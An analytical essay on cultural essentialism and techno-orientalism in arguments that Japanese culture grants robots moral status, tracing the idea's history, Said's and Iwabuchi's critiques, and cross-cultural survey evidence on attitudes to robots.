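# Cultural essentialism and techno-orientalism in debates about the moral status of AI

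## The claim that Eastern cultures welcome robot persons

Many writers on robots and artificial intelligence hold that some cultures are more ready than others to accept machines as companions, or even as persons, and they nearly always name Japan as the example. On this account, Japanese religion finds spirit in rocks, trees and tools as well as in people, so Japanese people see a robot as one more thing with a spirit. Western publics, raised to distinguish sharply between persons and objects, are supposedly suspicious of the same robot. The claim is common in anthropology, robotics and journalism, and some philosophers use it as evidence that denying robots moral status is a Western habit.

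Critics see the claim that Eastern cultures welcome robot persons as an example of cultural essentialism, which treats a culture as having a fixed, shared inner character that explains what its members think and do. They also see it as an example of techno-orientalism, which depicts East Asia in terms of advanced technology, as a robot-filled future to admire or fear.

### The case at its strongest

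A defender of this claim can start from practices that any visitor to Japan may observe, several of which Naho Kitano lists in *'Rinri'* (2006). People take broken tools they have used for years to a temple or shrine for ritual burning instead of throwing them away. Some drivers take their cars to a shrine at New Year to pray against accidents. In December 2005, the company Tmsuk took its humanoid robot Kiyomori to the Munakata Taisha shrine and prayed for the robot's safety and the success of the industry.

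A society with such customs, the defender continues, draws the line between persons and things in a different place from Christian and post-Christian societies, so its members need no argument to see a robot as something other than equipment. If a large, modern, technically advanced society draws the line elsewhere, then a European or American who finds it obvious that nobody can wrong a machine may be expressing their upbringing rather than a fact about machines. This kind of inference is respectable, because people have often mistaken local custom for a law of nature, and comparing their society with others is one way they have discovered the mistake.

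### Moral status, animism, Shinto and Buddhism

A being has moral status when it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it and not merely damage it. Tormenting a stray dog wrongs the dog itself, whereas scratching a parked car wrongs only the car's owner. "Person" usually marks the highest grade of moral status, the one adult humans have, and a robot might in principle have a lower grade. People's affection for a robot does not show that it has moral status, since people also cherish wedding rings, which cannot be wronged.

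Animism means attributing life, soul or spirit to things that biology counts as lifeless. The English anthropologist Edward Burnett Tylor introduced the word in the nineteenth century for what he took to be a primitive stage of religion. Scholars have disputed it ever since, partly because of that origin and partly because it covers such different practices. Some anthropologists have revived it in a different sense, and Fabio Gygi reviews their work in *Robot Companions* (2018). For Graham Harvey, animism is the recognition that people live among many persons, only some of them human. For Nurit Bird-David, it is a way of relating in which people personify a thing in the course of socialising with it, rather than first deciding that it is a person.

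Shinto is the Japanese tradition of shrines, festivals and rites that honour kami, deities or sacred presences that worshippers associate with the sun, with particular mountains, trees and rocks, and sometimes with human beings. The usual translations, "gods" and "spirits", are both loose. A kami may protect a village or bring disaster on it, and much ritual aims to keep kami content. Historians of religion contest the popular account of Shinto as a nature worship passed down unbroken from prehistory.

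Buddhism reached Japan from the Asian mainland in the sixth century and for most of its history there shared sites and rites with the worship of kami. Its doctrine of buddha-nature, the potential for awakening, is relevant to robots because some Japanese schools extended it to plants and stones. The engineer Masahiro Mori, who devised the "uncanny valley" hypothesis about the unease that almost-human figures cause, took the doctrine further in *The Buddha in the Robot* (1974). In a passage that the Buddhist magazine Tricycle reprinted, Mori reasons that if all things have buddha-nature, then rocks, rivers, insects and bacteria have it, and so must machines and robots. This argument gives robots the same status as bacteria, which falls well short of treating them as persons.

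### Where the claim came from

Makoto Kureha, a critic of the idea, provides its fullest history in *日本人とロボット* ("Japanese People and Robots", 2021). Kureha traces it to a keynote lecture that the anthropologist Tadao Umesao gave in 1973 to an international congress of industrial designers in Kyoto. Umesao opened by declaring that animism, supposedly a primitive form of religion, was still alive in Japan. He said that development and the growth of cities were destroying the plants and animals in which the gods had once lodged, but that the gods had begun to settle in the city's buildings, machines and tools. As evidence, he pointed to the New Year customs of hanging sacred straw ropes on cars and bicycles and setting out ceremonial rice cakes for the telephone and the television.

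The earliest use of "techno-animism" that Kureha could find came ten years later, in the title of a 1983 essay by another anthropologist, Takuji Okuno, who developed the idea in a 2002 book. Okuno uses the term for the habit of dealing with machines as familiarly as with other living things. According to Okuno, East Asian villagers once talked with the animals and plants around them. Their descendants have lost that natural world and now see souls in machines, and young people are on friendly terms with cars, mobile phones, computers and robots. Okuno credits Buddhism with the villagers' familiarity with nature and holds Christianity responsible for the Western European belief that humans stand above animals and machines. It is unclear whether Okuno took the idea from Umesao.

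Two English-language books brought the idea to readers abroad in 1985. *Seventy-Seven Keys to the Civilization of Japan*, a guide for foreigners that Umesao edited, mentioned the new word. *The Culture of Anima*, by the historian of science Mitsukuni Yoshida and published by the car maker Mazda, did not use it. Yoshida argued from the belief that everything in the natural environment has a soul, or anima. He reasoned that an object made of natural materials therefore has one too, which comes alive when the object first works alongside a person as a tool. He saw the same outlook in factory workers who gave names to the robots beside them.

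The best-known version of the claim is a remark by the cartoonist Osamu Tezuka, creator of the robot boy Astro Boy. Tezuka said that the Japanese do not set man, "the superior creature", apart from the world about him, and that insects, rocks and robots are all one. He said that the West doubts robots as "pseudohumans", while in Japan "you find no resistance, simply quiet acceptance". The remark circulates today largely through popular writing such as Joi Ito's essay *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not* (2018), which gives neither date nor source for it. The remark is wrong about Japanese workplaces. In January 1982 The Christian Science Monitor, in *Japan debates robot promise of a 'brave new world'*, described union leaders who wanted consultation before companies installed any more robots. It also quoted a Tokyo University professor, Tetsuo Ihara, who considered robots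 a serious threat to employment and proposed a tax on each one. Tezuka could have answered that these people feared for their jobs and did not object to robots as imitation humans, but that would limit his claim to the second kind of objection.

Three academic works published in 2006 brought the idea to a wide readership in English. Anne Allison's *Millennial Monsters*, a study of Japanese toys and popular culture, described an "animist unconscious" that lets spirits, robots and animals share one imagined world. So many readers met the word "techno-animism" there that some now credit Allison with inventing it. Kureha corrected this mistake in a 2022 symposium talk. Allison was writing about a style of fantasy and the capitalism that sells it, and Gygi points out that the book avoids sweeping statements about what the Japanese believe.

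In *Spiritual robots* (2006), Robert Geraci compared religion and robotics in Japan and the United States and argued that the Japanese enjoy having robots around partly because Shinto teaches that the world is full of kami. In his account, robots share in that sacredness, which "makes them natural partners to human beings". Gygi found counter-evidence a few pages later in the same article. Japanese factories held consecration ceremonies for robots in the early 1980s but dropped the ceremonies as robots multiplied, and Geraci himself concludes that animism left the workplace once the novelty wore off. If the ceremonies reflected a belief that all things are sacred, they should not have stopped because robots became common.

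Robot ethicists most readily quote the version of this claim by Kitano, then at Waseda University, which is more guarded than its reputation suggests. The essay argues that belief in spirits spread from the sun, the moon and mountains to everyday utensils. It connects this belief to *rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics, which Kitano explains as the reasonable way to keep order and harmony in human relationships. A robot can enter that order through its owner. If the owner treats it properly, people will expect it to behave harmoniously in return, and society may accept it more easily. But Kitano also warns that Japan is not a uniform entity and that the essay uses "the West" only as a mirror. The spirit Kitano describes is tied to the owner's identity, is present in the robot only while the owner is using it, and has nothing to do with the robot minds of Western science fiction.

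Some of these qualifications were lost when Connor Wright (2021) summarised the essay for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in *Animism, Rinri, Modernization; the Base of Japanese Robotics*. Wright keeps the point that a tool's spirit is not a mind of its own, but omits the warning about uniformity and describes "Japanese culture" as a whole as recognising that natural and technological phenomena have souls intertwined with human ones. Wright calls the result "a beautiful sight".

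Ito's essay shows how the idea reaches a general audience. Ito, who directed the MIT Media Lab when he wrote it, recalls a Honda Foundation meeting in the late 1980s at which a Japanese professor, whose name he has forgotten, credited Shinto with Japan's success in integrating robots. The professor showed a picture of a factory robot that wore a cap, had a name and was treated as a colleague, and contrasted this with the Luddites, the English workers who smashed automated looms. Ito repeats the argument, calls Shinto the official religion of Japan (which has had none since the constitution of 1947), and conjectures that Western fear of robots may come from slaveholders' fear of revolt. He ends by urging readers to think about what rights robots deserve and to give up the idea that humans are a special class.

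Japanese engineers also make this claim about their own culture. In Time's *Man's Best Friend*, the Waseda physicist Shuji Hashimoto finds it unsurprising that a machine should have a soul, since the Japanese see personality in animals, trees and mountains. Kureha quotes several roboticists who say much the same, including Shuro Nakajima, who admitted in 2018 that people had already made the point to exhaustion. Foreigners who had lived in Japan have helped spread the claim too. *Robot Double*, a study of the android builder Hiroshi Ishiguro, names the journalist Timothy Hornyak and the roboticist Frédéric Kaplan, who both attributed the Japanese liking for humanoids to Buddhism and animism. By December 2023, "Techno-Animism" was the name of a collection of digital artworks, which Moe Wang describes in *Decoding Japan's Friendly Relationship With Robots Through Emi Kusano's 'Techno-Animism'*.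 The works show plump, smiling robots living among children and old people.

### Four premises

These writers all share a set of claims, which Kureha separates into an observation, an explanation and an evaluation. Debates about moral status add a fourth step, and the whole argument runs as follows.

- P1, the observation: people in Japan, unlike Westerners, see soul in artefacts, robots included, and are friendly towards them.
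- P2, the explanation: this difference comes from different traditional views of nature and animals, above all religious ones.
- P3, the evaluation: the Japanese attitude suits the coming society, in which people and robots will live together, better than the Western attitude does.
- P4, the step to moral status: cultures with this attitude show that the denial of moral status to robots is a Western prejudice.

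Few of the writers hold all of P1 to P4. Umesao's lecture contains P1 and P2. Okuno and Kitano add P3. Ito arrives at a popular form of P4, and the philosopher David Gunkel makes an academic case for it, using Japan as his example.

The premises are also more independent than they look when listed together. P1 could be true and P2 false if people were comfortable with robots mainly because of comics or employment policy rather than religion. Someone who rejects both P1 and P2 could still accept P3, believing that the attitude is worth spreading whoever holds it. P4 does depend on P1, because only a society that really does count robots among the beings that matter can serve as a counterexample to the West. P2 also supports P4, though writers seldom say so. Readers would take an attitude rooted in an ancient religious tradition more seriously as a challenge to a philosophical argument than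 a fondness for robots that an advertising campaign produced ten years ago.

P3 has drawn the least scrutiny, perhaps because it is so vague. Okuno calls techno-animism the sensibility that will usher in the century of the information revolution. Okuno's 2002 book blames war, terrorism, environmental destruction and the excessive pursuit of efficiency on an estrangement between humans and machines, which techno-animism would help to heal. Kureha replies that these problems have little in common, and that growing attached to a weapon, or treating it like an animal, is unlikely to prevent a war. Kitano makes the more modest and plausible claim that people who sense a spirit in robots will resist them less. The historical evidence for this is ambiguous. Commentators often attribute the smooth introduction of industrial robots in the 1980s to workers' habit of naming them, but Kureha cites a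 robotics pioneer, Makoto Nakayama, who gives lifetime employment as one reason workers did not fear for their jobs. If job security was the main reason for the smooth introduction, an animist public without it might resist robots as much as any other.

Kureha also thinks P3 resembles what the philosopher Masahiro Morioka calls eco-nationalism, the belief that the world could solve its environmental problems by adopting the culture and values of one's own nation. Techno-animism involves the same belief about problems with machines.

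### What the claim leaves unclear

Before testing any of this, Kureha asks what the words mean, and finds four places where the proponents are vague or disagree among themselves.

Proponents of this claim do not say who counts as Japanese. They do not explain whether the shared sense of soul in things extends to Hokkaido and Okinawa, which historically developed different cultures, or to the many foreigners who live in Japan. They also compare different regions. Kitano, who stresses Shinto, contrasts Japan with the West, while Okuno, who stresses Buddhism, contrasts East Asia with Western Europe. This difference matters for any conclusion about "Eastern cultures". Shinto is peculiar to Japan, so it cannot explain attitudes in Korea or China. An explanation based on Buddhism ought to hold in those countries too, but almost all the examples given are Japanese.

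The word "soul" is no clearer. In philosophy it has traditionally covered both mind and life, psychologists use "animism" for seeing life in everything, and in religious settings a soul may be something divine. Umesao mainly means divinity, while Okuno means life and mind. The difference matters for moral status. A rice cake placed in front of a television is an offering to a god living in it, but a television that houses a god need not be able to suffer or have interests, whereas one with a mind might. Okuno speaks of minds in machines but does not quite believe in them. According to Kureha, Okuno grants that people who feel loved by a pet robot are making a self-satisfied assumption, but adds that they are only assuming it with dogs and cats too. Kureha rejects the comparison because comparative psychologists have gathered evidence about what animals feel and think, and Okuno gives no good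 reason to set it aside.

The age of the attitude is also uncertain. Umesao, Okuno and Kitano all describe the belief that artefacts have souls as a late extension of an older reverence for nature. But Japanese folklore includes *tsukumogami*, tools that acquire a soul after long use and turn into gods or monsters. An illustrated tale about them dates back to the Muromachi period (roughly 1336 to 1573), and forerunners appear in a story collection from the earlier Heian period. Kureha suspects that the proponents overlooked this material because they were attached to a story about the Japanese living in harmony with nature.

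The last ambiguity is the most serious because it lies within P1. Seeing a soul in a thing and being friendly to it are different attitudes, and Okuno pairs them without explanation. A man who hits his television because the picture is bad is treating it as a living thing, but not in a friendly way. Kureha cites a study by Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues of children who "abused" a robot out of curiosity, for fun or because someone told them to, although they saw it as humanlike and not as a mere machine. The *tsukumogami* also support this distinction, since some of them take revenge on human beings. P1 therefore contains two claims that need separate evidence, and the surveys so far support the one about souls better than the one about friendliness.

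## Cultural essentialism, Orientalism and techno-orientalism defined

Essentialism, Orientalism and techno-orientalism are separate charges, although critics often make them together, and each needs its own evidence.

Cultural essentialism is the mistake of explaining what people think or do by a fixed cultural character, and a writer can make it about any culture. "Texans distrust government because independence is in the Texan character" is an essentialist claim. Orientalism divides the world into East and West and describes the East from a position of Western power. Techno-orientalism does this with imagery taken from machines. Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner*, which fills a future Los Angeles with East Asian signs and noodle stalls, is a standard example, although it offers no theory of what Japanese people believe.

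### Said's Orientalism

"Orientalism" was the neutral name of an academic field until the literary scholar Edward Said made it a term of criticism. In *Orientalism*, Said (1978) gives the word three meanings that he considers interdependent. In the academic sense, anyone who teaches or researches the Orient is an Orientalist. In a wider sense, Orientalism is a style of thought that takes a basic distinction between "the Orient" and "the Occident" as the starting point for theories, novels and political reports. The third sense covers the institutions through which Europeans, from roughly the late eighteenth century, studied, taught about, settled and ruled the Orient. Critics who accuse robot ethicists of Orientalism mean the second sense, the style of thought.

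Unequal power distinguishes Orientalism from ordinary stereotyping. Said's example is the novelist Gustave Flaubert, who met an Egyptian courtesan, Kuchuk Hanem, and turned her into an influential model of the Oriental woman. Flaubert, who was foreign, male and comparatively wealthy, spoke in her place and told his readers what made her "typically Oriental". Said took this encounter to be representative, because Europeans kept "the relative upper hand" whether they approached the East as scholars, missionaries, traders or soldiers.

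Said also rejected the essentialism that usually accompanied this power. He considered it "highly debatable" that any region's native inhabitants can be defined by a religion, culture or racial essence particular to that place.

This account fits Japan less clearly. Said wrote mainly about British and French dealings with the Middle East, and a critique on The Victorian Web faults the book for completely neglecting China and Japan. The omission matters because no European power colonised Japan, which had its own empire. Japanese roboticists with laboratories and press offices also have far more power to represent themselves than Kuchuk Hanem had. Anyone who applies Said's term to Japan has to explain how the West has the upper hand, and the theorists of techno-orientalism responded by changing the theory.

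### From the past to the future

Later writers usually trace the term "techno-orientalism" to *Spaces of Identity* (1995), by the media scholars David Morley and Kevin Robins. But Morley and Robins (1992), in *Techno-orientalism*, had already used it as the title of a journal article, when Japanese manufacturers were alarming their American and European competitors. Lozano Méndez (2009), in *Corrientes Contemporáneas y diversificación del Tecno-Orientalismo*, summarises the concept as Western writers adding advanced technology and business efficiency to the supposedly essential traits of the Japanese, and casting Japan as the West's rival for leadership of the modern world. Earlier Orientalists had placed the East in the past, but Morley and Robins noticed that Westerners now placed Japan in the future, reasoning that if the future is technological, and technology has become Japanese, then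 the future is Japanese too. This was frightening because the West had judged itself superior by its technology. Western commentators could keep their sense of superiority by deciding that the Japanese had succeeded only because they were "sub-human", a people without feeling.

The cultural critic Toshiya Ueno took up the idea in *Japanimation and Techno-Orientalism* (1996), a symposium paper about animated films. He objected to the worldwide fashion for Japanese popular culture, which he considered an effect of global capitalism. In a fuller version that the Yamagata documentary film festival (YIDFF) published, he repeats a report that the German band Kraftwerk based the robot gestures of its 1970s shows on Japanese businessmen in Europe. Ueno calls this figure the "Japanoid", because it corresponds to no actual Japanese person. He compares the image to a two-way mirror. Westerners look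 into it and see an imaginary Japan, while Japanese people use the Western misunderstanding to explain themselves. On this account, the West no longer has sole control of the image. Ueno attributes the invention of the techno-Orient to "information capitalism" rather than to the West, which he says invented the Orient.

Ueno adds that nobody can get past the mirror to a "real" Japan, which is a stronger claim than his argument needs. One can correct a particular error, such as the belief that Japanese workers never objected to robots, without claiming to know what Japan is like as a whole.

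Roh, Huang and Niu give the broadest definition of techno-orientalism in the introduction to their 2015 essay collection, *Technologizing Orientalism*. They define it as imagining Asia and Asians "in hypo- or hypertechnological terms", whether in fiction or in political discourse. Their earliest example is Dr. Fu Manchu, the villain the British novelist Sax Rohmer created in 1912, who commands all of science yet has to kidnap European engineers. They also find that Americans imagine Japan as an inventor and China as a vast human factory: "Japan creates technology, but China is the technology." Lozano Méndez finds a similar contrast in visions of doom, with a sterile Japan run by artificial intelligences and a filthy, overcrowded China. These differences complicate claims of a single "Eastern" attitude to machines.

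The breadth of this definition is a weakness. If it covers depictions of Asians with too little technology as well as too much, a critic can find techno-orientalism in almost any picture of Asia. The label is informative only if the critic also shows that the picture is distorted or presents a whole population as one type.

The robot worker of the 1980s meets both conditions. Iwabuchi (1994), in *Complicit exoticism*, quotes a German observer who complained in 1908 that the Japanese worker would hardly submit to the discipline of a modern factory, took holidays and came and went as he pleased, and left the company if anyone scolded him. Seventy years later, Western commentators described diligence and obedience as Japanese nature. If the workers had changed by then, which is plausible, they had acquired these traits within living memory, so the traits were not an essence.

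### Why praise can be orientalist

The hostile image of the Japanese as robots and the friendlier image of them as a people at peace with robots can appear in the same article. Writing for The American Interest in 2010, the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson recalled how American media in the 1980s had stereotyped Japanese salaried men as automatons who slaved around the clock for "Japan, Inc.", portrayals she called disparaging. Later in the article, she explained Japan's enthusiasm for robots partly by Shinto, within which, she wrote, robots are living things. She added that "the Japanese way of thinking" does not clearly separate what is living from what is not. Both images weaken the boundary between person and machine, one by likening the Japanese to machines and the other by saying that they regard machines as fellow living things. Both also single out the Japanese and treat them as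 a uniform group.

Robertson later wrote a book that challenges the stereotype of a robot-loving Japan, but a reviewer for The Japan Society found that she sometimes made broad generalisations in it about "the Japanese" and how they perceive the world.

Compliments of this kind have a long history. Said observed that many early European enthusiasts overvalued the Orient "for its pantheism, its spirituality, its stability". Almost without exception, a reaction followed, and the same Orient suddenly appeared backward, barbaric and undemocratic. The German Romantic Friedrich Schlegel, for example, went from enthusiasm for India to revulsion. The reversal was easy because admirers and detractors described the Orient in the same way and disagreed only about whether its traits were good. Iwabuchi gives the example of Japanese and American propagandists in the 1930s and 1940s, who agreed that the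 Japanese were collectivist and Westerners individualist. The Allies took the Japanese government's flattering portrait of a united people and presented it as "an obedient mass with but a single mind". Tezuka's remark about robots could be reversed in the same way, because a hostile reader could see docility in the "quiet acceptance" that an admirer sees as harmony.

Admirers may also care less about the people they praise than about a fault in their own society. Said made this criticism of Karl Marx, who he thought valued Asians less as human beings than as part of a Romantic story of redemption. A writer who presents Japan as the cure for Western arrogance towards machines risks the same mistake, because Japanese people who dislike robots, or do not think about them, do not fit the argument.

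Praise is orientalist when a writer credits a whole people with the opposite of a Western failing and ignores those who do not fit the description. A visitor who admires the design of a particular robot, or the patience of the staff in a particular nursing home, is not being orientalist, because the visitor has made no claim about the Japanese in general.

### Nihonjinron and self-orientalism

Many of the writers who present the friendly image are Japanese, which raises the question of how an account that Japanese people give of themselves can be orientalist. Part of the answer lies in *nihonjinron*, a genre of popular and scholarly books on what supposedly makes the Japanese unique. Iwabuchi dates the genre to the 1930s, when intellectuals disillusioned with the West and a government at odds with the Western powers both wanted a distinctively Japanese account of Japanese society. He follows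 the sociologists Ross Mouer and Yoshio Sugimoto, who say that *nihonjinron* writers assume that Japanese society is a harmonious whole and that all or most Japanese share one national character. These writers usually contrast Japan with a West that they also treat as uniform.

Ruth Benedict, a foreigner who had never been to Japan, wrote what became one of the genre's most influential works, *The Chrysanthemum and the Sword* (1946), which contrasted a Japanese culture of shame with an American culture of guilt. In 1967 the anthropologist Chie Nakane started a boom in the genre with a study that explained Japanese society by its vertical relationships, such as those between superiors and subordinates in a company. A Japanese research institute counted at least 700 books of nihonjinron published between 1945 and 1978. By 1982 Nakane's book had sold an estimated 760,000 copies, and the psychiatrist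 Takeo Doi's book on dependence more than 1.25 million. Umesao gave his 1973 lecture on the gods in Japanese machines during the years when theories of Japanese uniqueness sold best.

On Iwabuchi's evidence, nihonjinron peaked in the 1970s, before cyberpunk, and he reports that fewer such books appeared in the 1980s. This conflicts with the account of Roh and colleagues, who draw on the literary scholar Kumiko Sato and write that nihonjinron lost currency with the surrender of 1945 until American cyberpunk fiction revived it in the 1980s. Cyberpunk may instead have given the existing belief in Japanese uniqueness a technological form. That would fit Sato's observation, in *How Information Technology Has Not Changed Feminism and Japanism* (2004), that Japan has presented itself as a mixture of exotic primitivism and high-tech supremacy. Techno-animism, which locates ancient spirits in new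 machines, is a good example of that mixture.

Self-orientalism is the practice of adopting and promoting an exotic image of one's own culture. Iwabuchi takes the term from Miller, who described the "rare spectacle of a culture vigorously determined to Orientalise itself". Iwabuchi sees this as more than submission to Western opinion, because Japanese elites used the contrast with the West for their own purposes. When labour unions became popular in the 1910s, for example, advocates of a "household" ideology compared companies and the nation to families, which made industrial conflict look like a Western disease. Talk of "we Japanese" also left out the Ainu, the Korean minority and the *burakumin*, a group descended from outcasts. Iwabuchi calls the relation between Western Orientalism and Japanese self-orientalism a "profound complicity", because each side uses the other to define itself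 and to silence disagreement at home.

He distinguishes self-orientalism from Occidentalism, the practice of stereotyping the West in return. Self-orientalists talk mainly about themselves, and their picture of the West has given them no power to dominate it. Not every book of nihonjinron is self-orientalist. An author may describe the Japanese as uniquely hardworking without exoticizing them, which is essentialist but not self-orientalist.

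Said noted that Arab authors were publishing analyses of "the Arab mind", supposed that Japanese authors were doing something similar, and concluded that the modern Orient "participates in its own Orientalizing". He also denied that insiders are necessarily better placed than outsiders to describe a culture. A Japanese roboticist has good evidence about his own upbringing and the customs of his neighbourhood, but when he says that "the Japanese" see personality in trees, he needs the same evidence as a foreigner would, because he is describing what more than a hundred million other people think.

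### Telling an essentialist claim from a generalisation

None of this makes it wrong to compare populations. The difference between a comparison and an essentialist claim becomes clear when one asks what evidence would refute each. Here are four invented sentences on the same subject:

- "In 2023, a larger share of Japanese than of American respondents said that a robot could have a soul."
- "People in Japan are more likely than people in the United States to think that a robot could have a soul."
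- "People in Japan are more likely to think so because of Shinto."
- "The Japanese see soul in everything."

The sentence about respondents in 2023 is only about what certain people answered, so it would be false only if the record contained an error, for instance if the polling company had swapped the two columns of figures. If the translation was poor or the sample unrepresentative, the sentence would still be true, but readers would learn very little from it.

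The claim that "people in Japan are more likely" to hold a belief is a statistical generalisation from survey respondents to populations. It allows for disagreement within Japan and for change over time. Larger and more representative surveys that found no gap would refute it. So would evidence that the gap came from the wording, since *kokoro*, a Japanese word for heart, mind and feeling, does not mean what many Americans mean by "soul". Japanese people who reject the belief do not refute the claim, however many there are, as long as a larger share of Americans reject it.

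Adding "because of Shinto" turns the generalisation into a causal claim, which the gap alone cannot establish. The claim would be less plausible if South Koreans, who have no Shinto tradition, gave the same answers as the Japanese, if the gap had appeared only after robot comics became popular, or if Japanese people who take part in shrine rites were no more likely to hold the belief than those who do not. A defender might answer that Shinto has influenced everyone in Japan, including people who never visit a shrine. That may be so, but the defender then has to name some other finding that would count against the claim, because if no finding could, "Shinto" is just another name for the Japanese character.

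"The Japanese see soul in everything" is the hardest to refute, although it looks the easiest. Taken literally, it is false if one Japanese person sees no soul in some object. Few speakers mean it literally. Some mean "most Japanese people" and would give it up if a good survey found otherwise. They have only worded a generalisation carelessly. Others mean it as people mean "dogs have four legs", which remains true although some dogs have three. They treat any Japanese person who doesn't fit the claim as an exception who has become Westernised or lost touch with their own tradition. No number of exceptions would refute the claim on that reading, because it describes what a "real" Japanese person would think rather than what people in Japan think.

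Nakane's book contains an argument of this protective kind. She accepts that an observer may detect European-style social classes in Japan, but discounts this evidence on the grounds that such stratification "does not really reflect Japan's social structure".

This test applies to claims rather than authors, since the same author often makes both kinds of claim. Kitano, for example, explained Japanese attitudes by a belief in spirits but warned in the same essay that Japan is not uniform. Wording doesn't settle whether a claim is essentialist either, since a careful researcher may write "the Japanese" for brevity, while a careless one may cite percentages and still treat a culture as having a fixed essence.

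### The limits of the charge

A belief with an orientalist origin can still be true, and philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to infer that a belief is false from where it came from. In the 1980s fear and resentment helped to spread the image of a Japan full of robots, but Japan did have many robots. Robertson's article lists 295 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers there, against 169 in Singapore, which came second. Said did not claim that an orientalist origin makes a belief false. He wrote that his study dealt mainly with the internal consistency of Orientalist ideas, whether or not they corresponded to a real Orient, and he warned readers not to treat Orientalism as a structure of lies that would blow away once someone told the truth.

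The origin of a belief can still weaken the case for it. If hundreds of articles say that the Japanese welcome robots, but many of them repeat the same few remarks or what officials and companies wanted people to believe, the claim has less support than the number of articles suggests. Surveys and experiments are then needed to find out whether it is true, and the belief's origin is a poor reason to dismiss their results in advance.

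Opposition to essentialism can also go too far. A critic who rejects every comparison of Japan with another country would forbid researchers to report real differences, including some that matter to nurses, designers and patients. Such a critic may also essentialise the West. Said placed Aeschylus, Dante, Victor Hugo and Marx within one style of thought, and a reader could easily go on to treat orientalism as part of the Western character. Said warned against this, writing that "the answer to Orientalism is not Occidentalism".

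Iwabuchi shows how to avoid both errors. He grants that Japanese social relationships are predominantly hierarchical, a generalisation about a population, but denies that this is a "cultural given". He asks how the hierarchy developed and who has maintained it.

A recent reply to the critics shows how hard this is to do consistently. Gray (2026), in *Living with Robots, Life with Robots*, a master's thesis based on fieldwork among Japanese robotics groups, objects that scholars have mostly criticized what roboticists say about culture instead of asking how they use it. Gray treats participants' references to Shinto and Buddhism as "cultural vocabularies" for explaining and justifying their work, not as evidence of a single Japanese worldview. This distinction is sound and compatible with the critique of essentialism. But one of Gray's informants, an older man in Tokyo who lives with a companion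 robot, suggests that the tendency to accept such things as family may be stronger in Japan than elsewhere. Gray then calls the cultural context he provides "crucial for understanding why this symbiosis took root in Japan". This uses one man's hedged opinion to explain a national difference that an interview with him cannot establish.

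## Whether people in Japan treat machines differently

The first premise, P1, is that people in Japan see soul in artefacts and are friendly towards them. Testing it requires separating four questions that writers on Japan often treat as one: whether a robot has a mind or soul, whether people like robots, whether it is wrong to harm one, and whether robots should have rights. An answer to one is weak evidence about the others. A girl may adore her robot dog without thinking it feels anything. A shopkeeper who is certain that delivery robots have no minds may still think it wrong for teenagers to kick one, because it belongs to somebody.

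### Liking robots

Early surveys comparing countries did not support the belief that Japanese people are unusually fond of robots. *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots* (Castelo and Sarvary, 2022) describes a small 2005 survey of six nationalities by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues. Americans had the most positive attitudes and Mexicans the most negative, with the Japanese in between. *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots* (Yam, Tan and colleagues, 2023) cites a seven-country survey that Bartneck's team published in 2007 as a case of Westerners reacting more positively than people in the East. Respondents who had interacted with Aibo, Sony's robot dog, had less negative attitudes than those who had not. But Bartneck's team also suggested that the Japanese, who had met more robots, had learned more about what robots could not do.

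Questionnaires record only what people are willing to say, so Karl MacDorman and colleagues added an implicit association test in *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (2009). In this test, people sort words or pictures under time pressure, and the experimenter infers a mental link between two categories from how fast people sort them together. Japanese respondents rated robots as warmer than Americans did on the questionnaires, according to Ikari, Sato and colleagues in *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (2023). Yet both groups said they preferred humans to robots, and in the implicit test both linked weapons more with robots than with humans. Yam and colleagues report that this link was only slightly stronger among the Americans. Few researchers followed MacDorman's example, and Diana, Kawahara and colleagues still complained in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison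 on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (2022) that earlier studies had relied almost exclusively on questionnaires.

Haring and colleagues (2014) compared Japanese and European respondents and found that neither group was more positive about robots or more afraid of them. The Japanese had seen more robots on television and in comics, while the Europeans had more personal experience with them. The result can also depend on the question. In a 2017 survey by the Nomura Research Institute, Americans were more interested than Japanese or Germans in buying a household robot, but the Japanese felt most comfortable with robots as part of daily life.

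Castelo and Sarvary suspected that whether people in Japan react differently to robots depends on how human the robots look. In their first experiment, they showed 250 Americans and 143 Japanese a picture of one of three robots and asked how creeped out, uneasy and unnerved they would feel around it. They reversed the answers to get a comfort score from 0 to 10. Americans were more comfortable than the Japanese with Jibo and Kuri, two small home robots that look little like people. The American score fell from about 7.2 for these robots to 4.9 for Nadine, an android that its designer built to look like herself. The Japanese score fell only from about 6.2 to 5.5, a drop that could be due to chance.

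A second experiment, with 200 Americans and 193 Japanese, added a photograph of Nadine's designer. Some participants read that she was human, and others read that she was a robot.

| Picture | Comfort, United States | Comfort, Japan |
|---|---|---|
| The designer, labelled as a human | 8.35 | 7.42 |
| Kuri | 6.77 | 6.97 |
| The designer, labelled as a robot | 4.61 | 5.68 |
| Nadine | 3.34 | 5.19 |

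The Japanese and American participants put the pictures in the same order, but the Americans made larger distinctions between them. Castelo and Sarvary had expected this because of Shinto. Like Ito, they wrongly call Shinto the official religion of Japan.

In their third experiment, Castelo and Sarvary told some participants that Pepper, a humanoid robot used in shops, could understand and express emotions. This lowered the Americans' comfort with Pepper from 6.78 to 5.86 and raised that of the Japanese from 5.02 to 5.64. Even then, the Japanese participants were no more comfortable with Pepper than the Americans were. Castelo and Sarvary reject the common belief that Japanese people are more comfortable with robots overall. Their results support the narrower claim that a robot's likeness to humans puts Americans off more than it does Japanese people.

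In a study of 360 American, 310 Japanese and 314 Chinese adults, the Chinese expected to enjoy a warm conversation with a chatbot more than one with a stranger, while the Americans expected the opposite. The Japanese fell between the two. The participants then read a conversation after which one person reported a lasting emotional connection with either a chatbot or another person. The Americans and the Japanese approved less when the connection was with a chatbot, by about the same amount, while the Chinese showed no clear preference. Averaging the Japanese and Chinese responses as "East Asian" would have hidden the similarity between the Japanese and the Americans on this question.

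### Seeing a mind or a soul in robots

The evidence that Japanese respondents attribute more mind to robots is more consistent. In a survey by Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues (2008), which Castelo and Sarvary summarise, the Japanese were more likely than Koreans or Americans to assume that robots have autonomy and emotional capacity. In their own third experiment, Castelo and Sarvary asked participants to rate how far robots have a mind, a soul and consciousness on eleven-point scales. The Japanese gave higher average ratings than the Americans for mind (2.97 against 2.25), consciousness (3.24 against 1.38) and soul (2.93 against 0.71), with the widest gap for soul.

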